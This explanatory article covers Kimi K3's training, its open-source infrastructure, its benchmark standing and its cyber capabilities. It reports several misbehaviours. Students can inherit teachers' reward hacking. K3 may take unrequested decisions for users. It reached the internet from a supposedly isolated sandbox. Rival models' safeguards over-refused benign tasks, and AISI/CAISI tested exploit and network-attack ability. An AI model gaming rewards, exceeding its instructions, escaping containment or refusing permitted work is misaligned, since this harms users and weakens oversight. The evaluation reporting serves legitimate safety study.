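Nine separate models of this size would be impractical for customers, so Moonshot combined them into one by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. "On-policy" means the student writes the answers and the teacher judges them. In the older method, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. *SMOPD* (2026), a paper on a related technique, points out that these answers don't match what the student encounters when it works alone. If the student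 makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has seen no examples of how to continue from there.

For each task, the system selects the teacher with the matching domain and effort level. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The student's reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, kept within a fixed range. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another model trained by this method, writes such a reward as follows (with slightly simplified symbols):

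r = clip( log( q(y | h) / p(y | h) ), −c, c )

- y is the token the student has just written, and h is everything before it.
- p is the probability the student gave to that token, and q is the probability the teacher gives it.
- clip replaces anything below −c with −c and anything above c with c.

K3's reward has the same basic form, and ArXivIQ gives Rmax as the name of its limit. Here are some examples with a limit of 5, chosen for illustration:

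| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Logarithm of the ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.0001 | −8.01 | −5 |

A positive reward makes the student more likely to produce the token again in a similar situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. The limit prevents a single token, like the one in the last row, from dominating an update.

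The student could also raise this reward by lowering the probability of its own token, because that probability is in the denominator. K3's formula therefore includes a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the reward as a fixed number when it calculates how to change the weights.

Without the limit, the average reward is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Say the student chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the teacher prefers 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards are 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, or −0.22 on average. Once the student also reaches 0.8 and 0.2, both rewards are zero, and no other probabilities give a higher average. (The average is the negative of a standard measure of difference, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

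Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single score for an attempt that may run to 100,000 tokens, without showing which tokens mattered. Distillation gives a separate reward for every token. It also takes fairly little compute for the teacher, which only has to read the student's answer and can process all its tokens in parallel.

The reward measures agreement with the teacher, and a correct answer earns no extra reward. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model distilled from six specialists, says that its developers switched off task scoring during this stage. A student trained with this kind of reward can also learn its teachers' undesirable behaviors, including any reward hacking that the hidden verifiers missed.

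The approach predates K3. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* credits it to DeepSeek V4, which had more than ten teachers, each for a different domain. *SMOPD* cites other work, including Xiaomi's MiMo, and says that merging specialists this way has worked better than mixing their rewards or averaging their weights. K3 varies the approach by using separate teachers for each effort level, so that one model can learn both to answer briefly and to work at length.

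*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* calls the merger lossless but doesn't compare the final model's scores with those of all nine specialists, which would be necessary to establish the claim.

### What Moonshot left out

K3's abstract does not state how much text the model was trained on, and neither do the detailed summaries of the report by Neurohive and ArXivIQ. K2's abstract gave a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens.

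Outsiders can't calculate how much computing the training took without knowing the number of tokens. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For K3, this is about 6 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. By the same estimate, K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which K3 would have passed after 4.8 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number used to train K2. K3 very probably took more computing than K2 despite its more efficient recipe, but the total could be from a few times as much to far more.

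The summaries don't give a cost either, and Moonshot has been reluctant to give one before. In November 2025, when news reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, Yang Zhilin said the figure wasn't official and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). That is a fair point about the total cost of developing a model, but a company could still state how many GPU hours the final run took.

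The training data is unpublished, so authors and publishers can't search it for their own work, and researchers can't check whether it contained questions from public benchmarks. Rots also counts nine smaller technical details that the report's main table doesn't specify, and had to choose values for them based on other evidence.

The Neurohive and ArXivIQ summaries also don't mention any safety training, such as a stage that taught K3 to refuse dangerous requests. Both describe post-training in terms of general, agentic and coding work. Moonshot may have included refusals among the fine-tuning examples or the general tasks.

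## The published training software: FlashKDA, MoonEP and AgentENV

Moonshot published these three tools under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unlike the license on K3's weights, it has no special conditions for large companies. Each tool reduces a different kind of waste. The requirements in the table come from the developers' pages for *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), *MoonEP* (Chen, Li, Wang and Wei, 2026) and *AgentENV* (kvcache-ai).

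| Tool | Problem | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FlashKDA | KDA layers use little of a GPU's computing power | Nvidia GPU of the Hopper generation or newer, CUDA 12.9, PyTorch 2.4 |
| MoonEP | GPUs wait for the one with the busiest experts | Several Nvidia GPUs connected by NVLink |
| AgentENV | Virtual computers sit idle while the model thinks | Linux 6.8 or newer with hardware virtualization (KVM) |

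### FlashKDA: 16 tokens at a time

In a KDA layer, each token changes the state that the next token reads. The model generates its answer one token at a time anyway, but during prefill, when it reads the prompt before answering, all the tokens are available from the start. A program that followed KDA's update rule literally would still need a million consecutive steps to read a million-token prompt.

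Those steps use the GPU badly. Most of its computing power is in its Tensor Cores, which only multiply matrices by other matrices. Updating the state for one token involves single vectors, so the work goes to the general-purpose cores. On an Nvidia H100, these reach about 67 trillion operations per second, while the Tensor Cores reach about 990 trillion at lower precision. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* points out that the loop also has to reload the 128 × 128 state for every token.

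FlashKDA processes the tokens in tiles of 16. It stacks their queries, keys and values into matrices with 16 rows, which suit the Tensor Cores. The tokens in a tile still affect each other, though. Each one writes a correction to the state, and that correction depends on what the earlier tokens have just written. For three tokens, the corrections might be:

u₁ = b₁
u₂ = b₂ − 0.5 u₁
u₃ = b₃ − 0.2 u₁ − 0.5 u₂

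Here b is the correction a token would make if it were alone in the tile. The numbers 0.5 and 0.2 depend on how much a token's key overlaps with an earlier token's key. Substituting the earlier lines into the later ones gives u₂ = b₂ − 0.5 b₁ and u₃ = b₃ − 0.5 b₂ + 0.05 b₁. Once the software has these coefficients, it can calculate all the corrections with one matrix multiplication.

For a full tile, the equations are (I + L)U = B, where L is a 16 × 16 matrix of overlaps. L has zeros on and above the diagonal because each token depends only on earlier ones. Its 16th power is therefore zero, so the inverse of I + L is exactly (I − L)(I + L²)(I + L⁴)(I + L⁸), which takes six small matrix multiplications to calculate.

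The overlaps don't depend on the state, so one GPU program can prepare all the tiles in parallel. A second program then carries the state from tile to tile, which takes 65,536 steps for K3's full context window instead of 1,048,576. Splitting the work this way was at least 15% faster than using one program in Moonshot's tests. The drawback is that the first program has to write six intermediate results per tile to the GPU's main memory, as *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes.

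The tiles add very little arithmetic. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both methods. For K3's head size, the formulas come to about 118,000 operations per token in each head with tiles and 115,000 without. With tiles, the Tensor Cores can do most of the arithmetic, and memory traffic falls from about 131,000 bytes per token to 2,900.

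### The overflow and the bound of −5

The calculation within a tile also has to include fading, because what token 3 wrote has faded by the time token 10 reads it, at a different rate in each channel. To fit this into a matrix multiplication, the software has to split the fading into one factor for token 3 and another for token 10. It does this by keeping a running product, Γ, of the forget rates since the start of the tile. The fading between the two tokens is Γ₁₀/Γ₃, so the software multiplies token 10's query by Γ₁₀ and token 3's key by 1/Γ₃.

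1/Γ can become too large for BF16 to store. In Kimi Linear, Moonshot's earlier trial model, a forget rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a channel had a rate of 0.001 for 13 tokens in a row, 1/Γ would be 10³⁹, and the largest number BF16 can store is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The ratio Γ₁₀/Γ₃ is never larger than 1, but the software can't compute it from a factor that overflows. Kimi Linear therefore calculated the fading separately for each pair of tokens within a tile. Tensor Cores can't do this calculation, so it became the bottleneck.

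K3 calculates the logarithm of each forget rate as

ln α = −5 × sigmoid(z)

where z is a number the model works out for each token and channel. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the logarithm lies between −5 and 0, and the forget rate is always above e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. Over 16 tokens the logarithms add up to no less than −80. That keeps 1/Γ below e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which BF16 can store.

The margin is small, because BF16's limit is about e⁸⁸·⁷ and a tile of 18 tokens could reach e⁹⁰. A 64-token chunk, the default in the open-source library flash-linear-attention, would need a bound of about −1.4 to avoid overflow without further rescaling, and its channels would then decay much more slowly.

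The bound of −5 probably restricts the model very little. A channel can lose at most 99.3% of its contents at a single token, but two such tokens in a row leave less than 0.005%.

### FlashKDA's speed and limits

Moonshot first published FlashKDA on April 30, 2026, three months before K3's weights. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that FlashKDA ran prefill 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as flash-linear-attention on Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. The gain was largest for batches of texts of different lengths, which servers normally have to handle.

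Diogenes says the bound on forgetting improves hardware use by an order of magnitude. The H20 benchmark can't confirm that, because flash-linear-attention also has a setting that takes advantage of the bound, so the measured gain may come mostly from better code. The benchmark also covers only the KDA calculation. FlashKDA doesn't speed up the experts or the full-attention layers, so the speedup for K3 as a whole is smaller.

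Programs built on flash-linear-attention can switch to FlashKDA automatically, but only when the model is running rather than training, the inputs are in BF16, the heads are 128 numbers wide, and the forget rates use the lower bound. Training requires a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and Moonshot published only the forward calculation. Siems and colleagues left FlashKDA out of their speed comparison because they were timing both passes. Moonshot also withheld its program for generating tokens one at a time and its planner for spreading a long text over the processors of a GPU.

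FlashKDA is thus more useful for running K3 than for training another model like it, and that is how it has been used so far. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has used it for K3's prefill since release day, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads offers a version of FlashKDA's interface for its own GPUs, described in *KDA*. Alternatives include the KDA prefill code in FlashInfer, a library for serving models, and the kernels for Nvidia GPUs presented in *cuDNN Linear Attention*.

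### MoonEP: equal work for every GPU

K3 spreads its experts over many GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. Quantile Balancing keeps the loads fairly even over a whole training step but not at every moment, and each layer takes as long as its busiest GPU.

In *ISER-MoE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem at Nvidia while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was reading prompts. On a mix of tasks, the busiest GPU had 20% more work than the average in a group of 4 GPUs, 44% more in a group of 8 and 124% more in a group of 24. Each GPU in a larger group holds fewer experts, so one popular expert has a greater effect on its load. The four busiest of the model's 384 experts received 13% of a layer's work, compared with the 1% they would have received if the work were spread evenly.

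MoonEP makes temporary copies of busy experts. Once the router has chosen experts for the current tokens, a planning program on the GPU decides which experts to copy and where to put the copies. MoonEP then sends their weights over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, into spare slots on less busy GPUs. Each copy processes some of the expert's tokens. In training, MoonEP also adds the copies' gradients to those of the original, so the expert learns from all its tokens.

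In a small example, 4 GPUs hold 8 experts, two per GPU. Each GPU starts with 50 tokens, and each token uses two experts. That makes 400 pieces of work, or 100 per GPU if the load is even. At each step, the planner brings the GPU furthest below 100 up to exactly 100 by moving work from the GPU furthest above 100.

| | GPU 1 (experts A, B) | GPU 2 (C, D) | GPU 3 (E, F) | GPU 4 (G, H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
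| As routed | 180 | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| GPU 4 gets a copy of A and 60 of its tokens | 120 | 110 | 70 | 100 |
| GPU 3 gets a copy of A and 30 of its tokens | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| GPU 1 gets a copy of C and 10 of its tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If computing time is proportional to the load, the layer now takes 100 units of time instead of 180, plus whatever time the copying adds.

The K3 report proves that a perfectly balanced plan always exists with at most E/R copied experts per GPU, for E experts on R GPUs. Each move the planner makes leaves one GPU exactly on target, and the planner never has to change that GPU's load again, so it needs at most R − 1 moves. The GPU that gives work away always has enough, because it is above the target and no other GPU can be short by more than the target. If giving work away leaves it below the target, as happens to GPU 1 in the example, a later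 move fills it up. Each GPU therefore receives work at most once, from one other GPU. That other GPU holds E/R experts, so the receiving GPU needs at most E/R copies. In the example the limit is two copies, and one was enough.

In training, MoonEP reserves spare slots for this worst case. With K3's 896 experts on 64 GPUs, for example, each GPU would need 14 slots. At 16 bits per weight, they would take up 0.9 GB, and the 32-bit gradients another 1.8 GB. This memory use doesn't grow with the number of layers, because all layers use the same slots in turn. For running a finished model, the developers recommend only three or four slots. If a GPU needs more experts than that, it reads the weights directly from another GPU's memory, which is slightly slower.

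According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, earlier systems such as ECHO and UltraEP set the number of copies in advance and can stall if no plan fits within that number.

### What fixed sizes save

Because every GPU receives the same number of tokens, MoonEP can reserve exactly the memory it needs. If each GPU starts with 4,096 tokens and each token uses 16 experts, every GPU receives 65,536 vectors. At K3's half width, these take up 0.47 GB. DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for the same job, has to reserve enough memory for all the tokens to go to one GPU, which would take 3.8 GB with 8 GPUs and 30 GB with 64.

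The constant size also keeps memory from breaking up into pieces too small to use, which happens when each step needs a different amount. It lets the CPU start the next calculation without waiting for the GPU to report how many tokens arrived.

MoonEP also reduces the amount of traffic. If several of a token's experts are on the same GPU, it sends the vector there only once. With 8 GPUs and experts chosen evenly at random, a token's 16 experts would be on about 7 different GPUs, so MoonEP would send about 7 vectors instead of 16. DeepEP instead reduces the precision of each vector to 8 bits.

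MoonEP's developers compared it with DeepEP on eight H20s. When the loads were even, MoonEP took about as long as DeepEP to send out the tokens, including the time for planning and copying, and it collected the results faster. As the loads became less even, MoonEP's times hardly changed, while DeepEP slowed down steadily and eventually ran out of memory in the training test.

Eight GPUs are a small group for a model like K3, and copying experts gets harder in larger groups. Peng and colleagues simulated a planner that copies experts directly from one GPU to another. In the worst 1% of cases, a single GPU had to send at least 7 copies in a group of 8 GPUs and 10 in a group of 24. Their own method, which borrows techniques from MoonEP and UltraEP, has the NVLink switch duplicate the weights, so the sending GPU transmits each expert only once.

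On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia's method raised prompt-reading speed by 17.4% for a mathematics test and 7.2% for agents' prompts. In a complete serving system, which also has to generate answers, output rose by only 1.4–1.9%. These results don't cover MoonEP, but they suggest that equal loads help most where GPUs process many tokens at once, as in training. Nvidia's software supports at most 384 experts per layer, so the researchers could only model K3, not run it.

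Open Source For You (2026) reports that MoonEP has an MIT license and that it contributed to K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. The second claim can't be right if the gain is measured in arithmetic operations, as Neurohive explains. MoonEP reduces the time GPUs spend waiting between operations, not the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, so any saving is in addition to the 2.5-fold gain.

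MoonEP runs only on Nvidia GPUs, though its developers are reviewing support for the Zhenwu PPU, a Chinese AI chip. A separate version, PFCCLab's *MoonEP ❤️ PaddlePaddle*, adapts it to PaddlePaddle, Baidu's alternative to PyTorch.

### AgentENV: virtual computers that can pause and fork

K3 practised on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Moonshot created 51,219,741 of them for training and evaluation, using 1,505,678 different images (ready-made disk contents, such as a code repository with everything needed to run it), an average of 34 sandboxes per image. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on another model, reports just over 100,000 sandboxes. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a similar service, reports millions.

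Many such systems use containers, which keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. At Moonshot, aggressive agents caused kernel panics and deadlocks in containers. AgentENV instead uses Amazon's Firecracker software to run each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. This lets an agent mount disks or start virtual machines of its own. If an agent crashes its kernel, the other sandboxes keep running.

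The other problem was that a sandbox can be idle for about 98% of the time it exists. A command may take a second to run, and the sandbox then waits while the model processes the result and generates its next action.

AgentENV has three operations that help with this and with training in general:

- Pause saves the sandbox and frees its processor time and memory. K3's training also used it for partial rollouts.
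- Fork makes copies of a running sandbox. The grading software can then run its tests in a copy without changing the original.
- Snapshot saves a state to return to if the environment fails.

Saving a virtual machine normally means writing out all its memory and disk. AgentENV saves only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot. For the disk, it closes the layer that holds the recent changes and puts an empty one on top, so it doesn't have to copy the old data. Sandboxes that start from the same snapshot share its memory, and each stores only its own changes.

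The K3 report gives 133 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 49 for resuming. Together that is less than a fifth of a second, which is short if the model takes ten seconds to choose its next command. AgentENV's project page gives under 100 milliseconds for a pause and under 50 for a resume. The two sources also differ on overcommitment, the ratio between the memory promised to the sandboxes and the memory the machine has. The report gives up to 6.5, and the project page gives 9.6 in production. The project page may describe a later version or a different workload.

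Fast sandboxes don't guarantee fast training. *NitroBox*, which presents a competing system, reports that creating, running and resetting containers takes up an important part of the time agents spend on practice tasks. But *Sandman* reports that preparing sandboxes in advance shortened the wait for grading and occupied more processor time, and it didn't establish a lasting speedup of the training itself. Moonshot's figures are for individual operations, so they don't show how much sooner K3's training finished.

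Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that AgentENV also has an MIT license. It runs on a single server after a short installation, and a workaround exists for servers without standard KVM. It doesn't encrypt its traffic, so it needs a trusted network. MarkTechPost's *Kimi AI and kvcache-ai Open Sources ‘AgentENV’* adds that a running sandbox can fork into at most 16 copies, all on the same server, and that the software for coordinating several servers is still a prototype. Running millions of sandboxes would therefore take more engineering.

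### What someone reproducing K3 would still need

Some of the missing software has substitutes. flash-linear-attention includes code for training KDA layers, although it may be slower than what Moonshot uses internally. AMD's *Pure KDA 300M on Primus* explains how the company trained a 300-million-parameter KDA model on 10 billion tokens with its own training software. The model's benchmark scores were within 1.5 percentage points of the same model's scores when trained with flash-linear-attention. This shows that KDA training works outside Moonshot, but the model has no experts or full-attention layers, so it doesn't test K3's overall design.

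AgentENV contains no code for reinforcement learning. A separate program has to give the model its tasks, calculate the rewards and update the weights. AgentENV accepts the same commands as E2B, an existing sandbox service, so a laboratory whose training software already works with E2B could connect that software to AgentENV without rewriting much.

The practice tasks are harder to replace. Someone with AgentENV can start a million sandboxes but still has to fill them with problems, working software and reliable checks. Moonshot needed 1.5 million images for K3. The unpublished pre-training text is hard to replace for the same reason, but on a larger scale.

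Even with all of that, most research groups would not have enough computing power. According to the K3 report, a single reinforcement learning experiment with a million-token context fits within a few hundred GPUs, which Moonshot presents as a saving. A more realistic project is to test the parts separately, for instance by training small models with and without the bound on forgetting, or by comparing MoonEP with DeepEP on more than eight GPUs.

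## How well the model performs, and its capacity for misuse

Moonshot's model card compares K3 with five other models on 45 benchmarks, using scores from July 2026 or earlier. K3's main rivals at the time were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model before K3. Here are ten of the results, with every model at its maximum effort. Scores are out of 100, except for GDPval-AA.

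| Benchmark | What the model has to do | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Engineering tasks on a command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| PostTrainBench | Improve a small language model by training it | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
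| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce work from real occupations | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 | 1510 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | – |
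| OmniDocBench | Turn page images into text, tables and formulas | 91.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.9 | – |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions with images | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 78.9 | – |

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A judge compares two models' work on the same task, and the difference in rating gives the expected share of wins. K3 is 61 points behind Fable 5, which on the usual Elo scale means the judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time.

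Some of the gaps are too small to matter, such as the one on GPQA Diamond, where K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about one question apart out of 198. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is more meaningful, with K3 ten points behind Fable 5. K3 was also well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems (23.4 against 32.3).

K3 scored highest on 14 of the 45 benchmarks, not counting versions with extra tools. It beat Fable 5 on 16 of the 41 that have scores for both, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 of 44. Despite the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in that count, Moonshot conceded in its July 16 launch post that K3's overall performance "still trails" both models. These counts depend on which benchmarks Moonshot chose, and a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of ten.

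### Differences in the test setup

An agent's score depends partly on its harness. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and compared the result with the best published scores of the other models, each obtained with a different harness. K3 led Fable 5 by 0.3 points in that comparison. Fable 5's score of 88.0 came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also tested K3 and scored it at 85.0, three points below Fable 5, according to its page on K3 as of December 2, 2026.

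Kimi Code doesn't always help K3, though. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's harness. On Moonshot's in-house Kimi Code Bench 2.0, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7) than with Kimi Code (72.9).

Hardware can affect scores on tasks that involve GPUs. On PostTrainBench, Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Nvidia's H20, but took the scores of Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 from the official results, which used the H100. The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's computing power for training, so K3's small lead over those two models probably understates the difference. For SWE-Marathon, Moonshot adjusted the speed requirements of the GPU tasks to the H20 and used a version of the benchmark from before its final 1.1 release, so those scores can't be compared with ones from the official version.

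Refusals are a bigger problem. Anthropic's safety filters flag some requests to Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged request sent through the API gets no answer, and the tester can retry it on the weaker Opus 4.8 (a "fallback") or count the task as failed. Fallbacks affected about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index and 35% in Moonshot's SWE-Marathon test, where they may have lowered Fable 5's score, according to the model card. Opus 4.8 scored higher on that test alone (40.0) than Fable 5 did with Opus as its fallback (35.0), so switching models may itself have contributed to the lower score.

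Refusals can change how models rank on Kimi Code Bench. The benchmark includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked 10 of the 80 tasks. If the blocked tasks counted as failures, Sol's score of 64.8 corresponds to about 74 on the other 70, slightly above K3's 72.9 on all 80. A customer who needs help with the blocked tasks would reasonably prefer K3, but the 64.8 is not a good measure of which model is better at programming.

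Moonshot made both Kimi Code Bench and PerceptionBench, a visual test, and outsiders can't check either. But K3 came second on both, so its good results don't depend on them.

### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single Intelligence Index. On July 17, K3 scored 57 and ranked third (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). K3 was then fourth, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. It was ahead of Opus 4.8, with 56, and GLM-5.2, which had scored 51.

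Later scores look much worse because Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder:

| Date (2026) | K3 at maximum effort | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 57 | Claude Opus 5: 61 |
| September 22 | 44 | Claude Opus 5: 51 |
| November–December | no current score | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

The September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. Opus 5's score fell ten points between July and September because the tests changed, and most of K3's drop has the same cause. On Terminal-Bench, for example, K3 scored 85.0% on version 2.1 but 12.6% on version 4.1. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes version 5.0 of the index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

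K3's 57 therefore can't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's 65. K3's only score on the December index is 17, at low effort. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is a better guide to the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a page on Moonshot's models, listed K3.1 Pro at 46 in late October, 19 points below Fable 5.2, and K3 is presumably further behind.

Other independent results from July broadly support third or fourth place. K3 ranked first on WebDev Arena, with an Elo rating of 1,678, according to ArXivIQ. Users there compare web pages built by two models, so the ratings reflect their preferences on appearance as well as working code. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, scored K3 just below Fable 5 on corporate finance questions (71.6 against 71.8) and financial analysis (54.4 against 56.3). On legal research, K3 scored 44.2, behind Fable 5 (49.5) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48.1).

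K3 scored very differently on two versions of AutomationBench, which tests how well agents carry out office processes across several online services. Moonshot measured 30.8% on 600 public tasks, while Artificial Analysis measured 53% on July 17 with its own version. K3 came first in both.

K3 also took time and money to run. Artificial Analysis put its average cost per index task at $0.94 in July, about half that of Opus 4.8 ($1.80) but three times that of GLM-5.2 ($0.32). On AA-Briefcase, which requires long office tasks based on thousands of files, K3 was second only to Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis reported on July 21 that it averaged nearly an hour per task there and cost more than Opus 4.8. By September, Opus 5 at medium effort scored 45 on the index at $2.19 per task, while K3 scored 44 at $2.00, so the open-weight model was no longer much cheaper at that level of performance.

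### Wrong answers and unrequested decisions

Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model makes up an answer to a factual question. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The rest are mostly questions that it declined to answer. The rate rose from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for K3 in the July test, while the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 46%. Converting these rates to answers per 100 questions gives a less alarming picture:

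| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (July 2026) | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| K3, maximum effort (July 2026) | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| K3, low effort (December 2026, newer version of the test) | 42 | 44 | 14 |

At maximum effort, K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers than its predecessor. It answered more questions correctly and declined fewer, and when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining. It did much worse at low effort, a cheap setting that a business might choose for simple questions, where it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

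Moonshot listed some other weaknesses at launch. K3's training emphasized long, difficult tasks, so it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when an instruction is ambiguous. Moonshot recommends stating explicitly the limits on what K3 may do. K3 also relies on its own earlier reasoning, and its output can become very unstable if the harness doesn't return that reasoning to it or if the user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. Independent test results could also be affected if the testers' software leaves the reasoning out.

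### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A model that is good at programming can also look for security flaws. Moonshot tested whether K3 could find flaws, which defenders need to do before they can fix them, and whether it could turn flaws into the working exploits that attackers need.

According to ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. It was much less reliable at building complete exploits. It failed in 75% of cases on tasks that involved taking control of an operating system's kernel. Sometimes it had most of what it needed but couldn't finish. In other cases it chose a poor strategy, got stuck in unproductive debugging or submitted work it hadn't tested properly.

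Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before the weights came out. Their assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23 and was updated on August 12. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and gives credit for each stage toward a full exploit. The other is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

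| | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with a full exploit | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was the strongest open-weight model in these tests, but far behind the best closed ones.

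K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and two of the best closed models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few for a good estimate of K3's true success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

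The institutes ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time, and they call the assessment preliminary. They also limited each network attempt to 100 million tokens. AISI has found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, later ran its own copy of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve tasks in early 2026. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set, open-ended research on real targets, but had no verified solution. Irregular found that K3 recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

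These results all show that K3 narrowed the gap with closed models but didn't close it. Before K3, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Testing such models also carries some risk. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that a configuration error let K3 reach the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment, with no known harm.

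### What K3 refuses

AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. They switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table above compares only skill. The public versions of those closed models have safeguards on.

K3 refuses many harmful requests in ordinary conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, compares several models on chat safety using the same software and judge. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for safety in conversations with several turns, just above K2-Horizon's 0.970. It refused fewer harmless requests than K2-Horizon, but also fewer directly harmful ones. So K3 evidently learned to refuse, even though the available summaries of its training don't mention a safety stage. This training seems to carry over poorly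 to agent work, where a harmful task can look like a series of ordinary technical steps.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), K3 scored 77%, close to GLM-5.3 (78.2%) and GLM-5.2 (77.5%). Beam, the model that the report introduces, scored 62.4%. A high score shows that a model has absorbed the material, but not that it would explain it to someone with bad intentions, or that the explanation would be enough for them to succeed.

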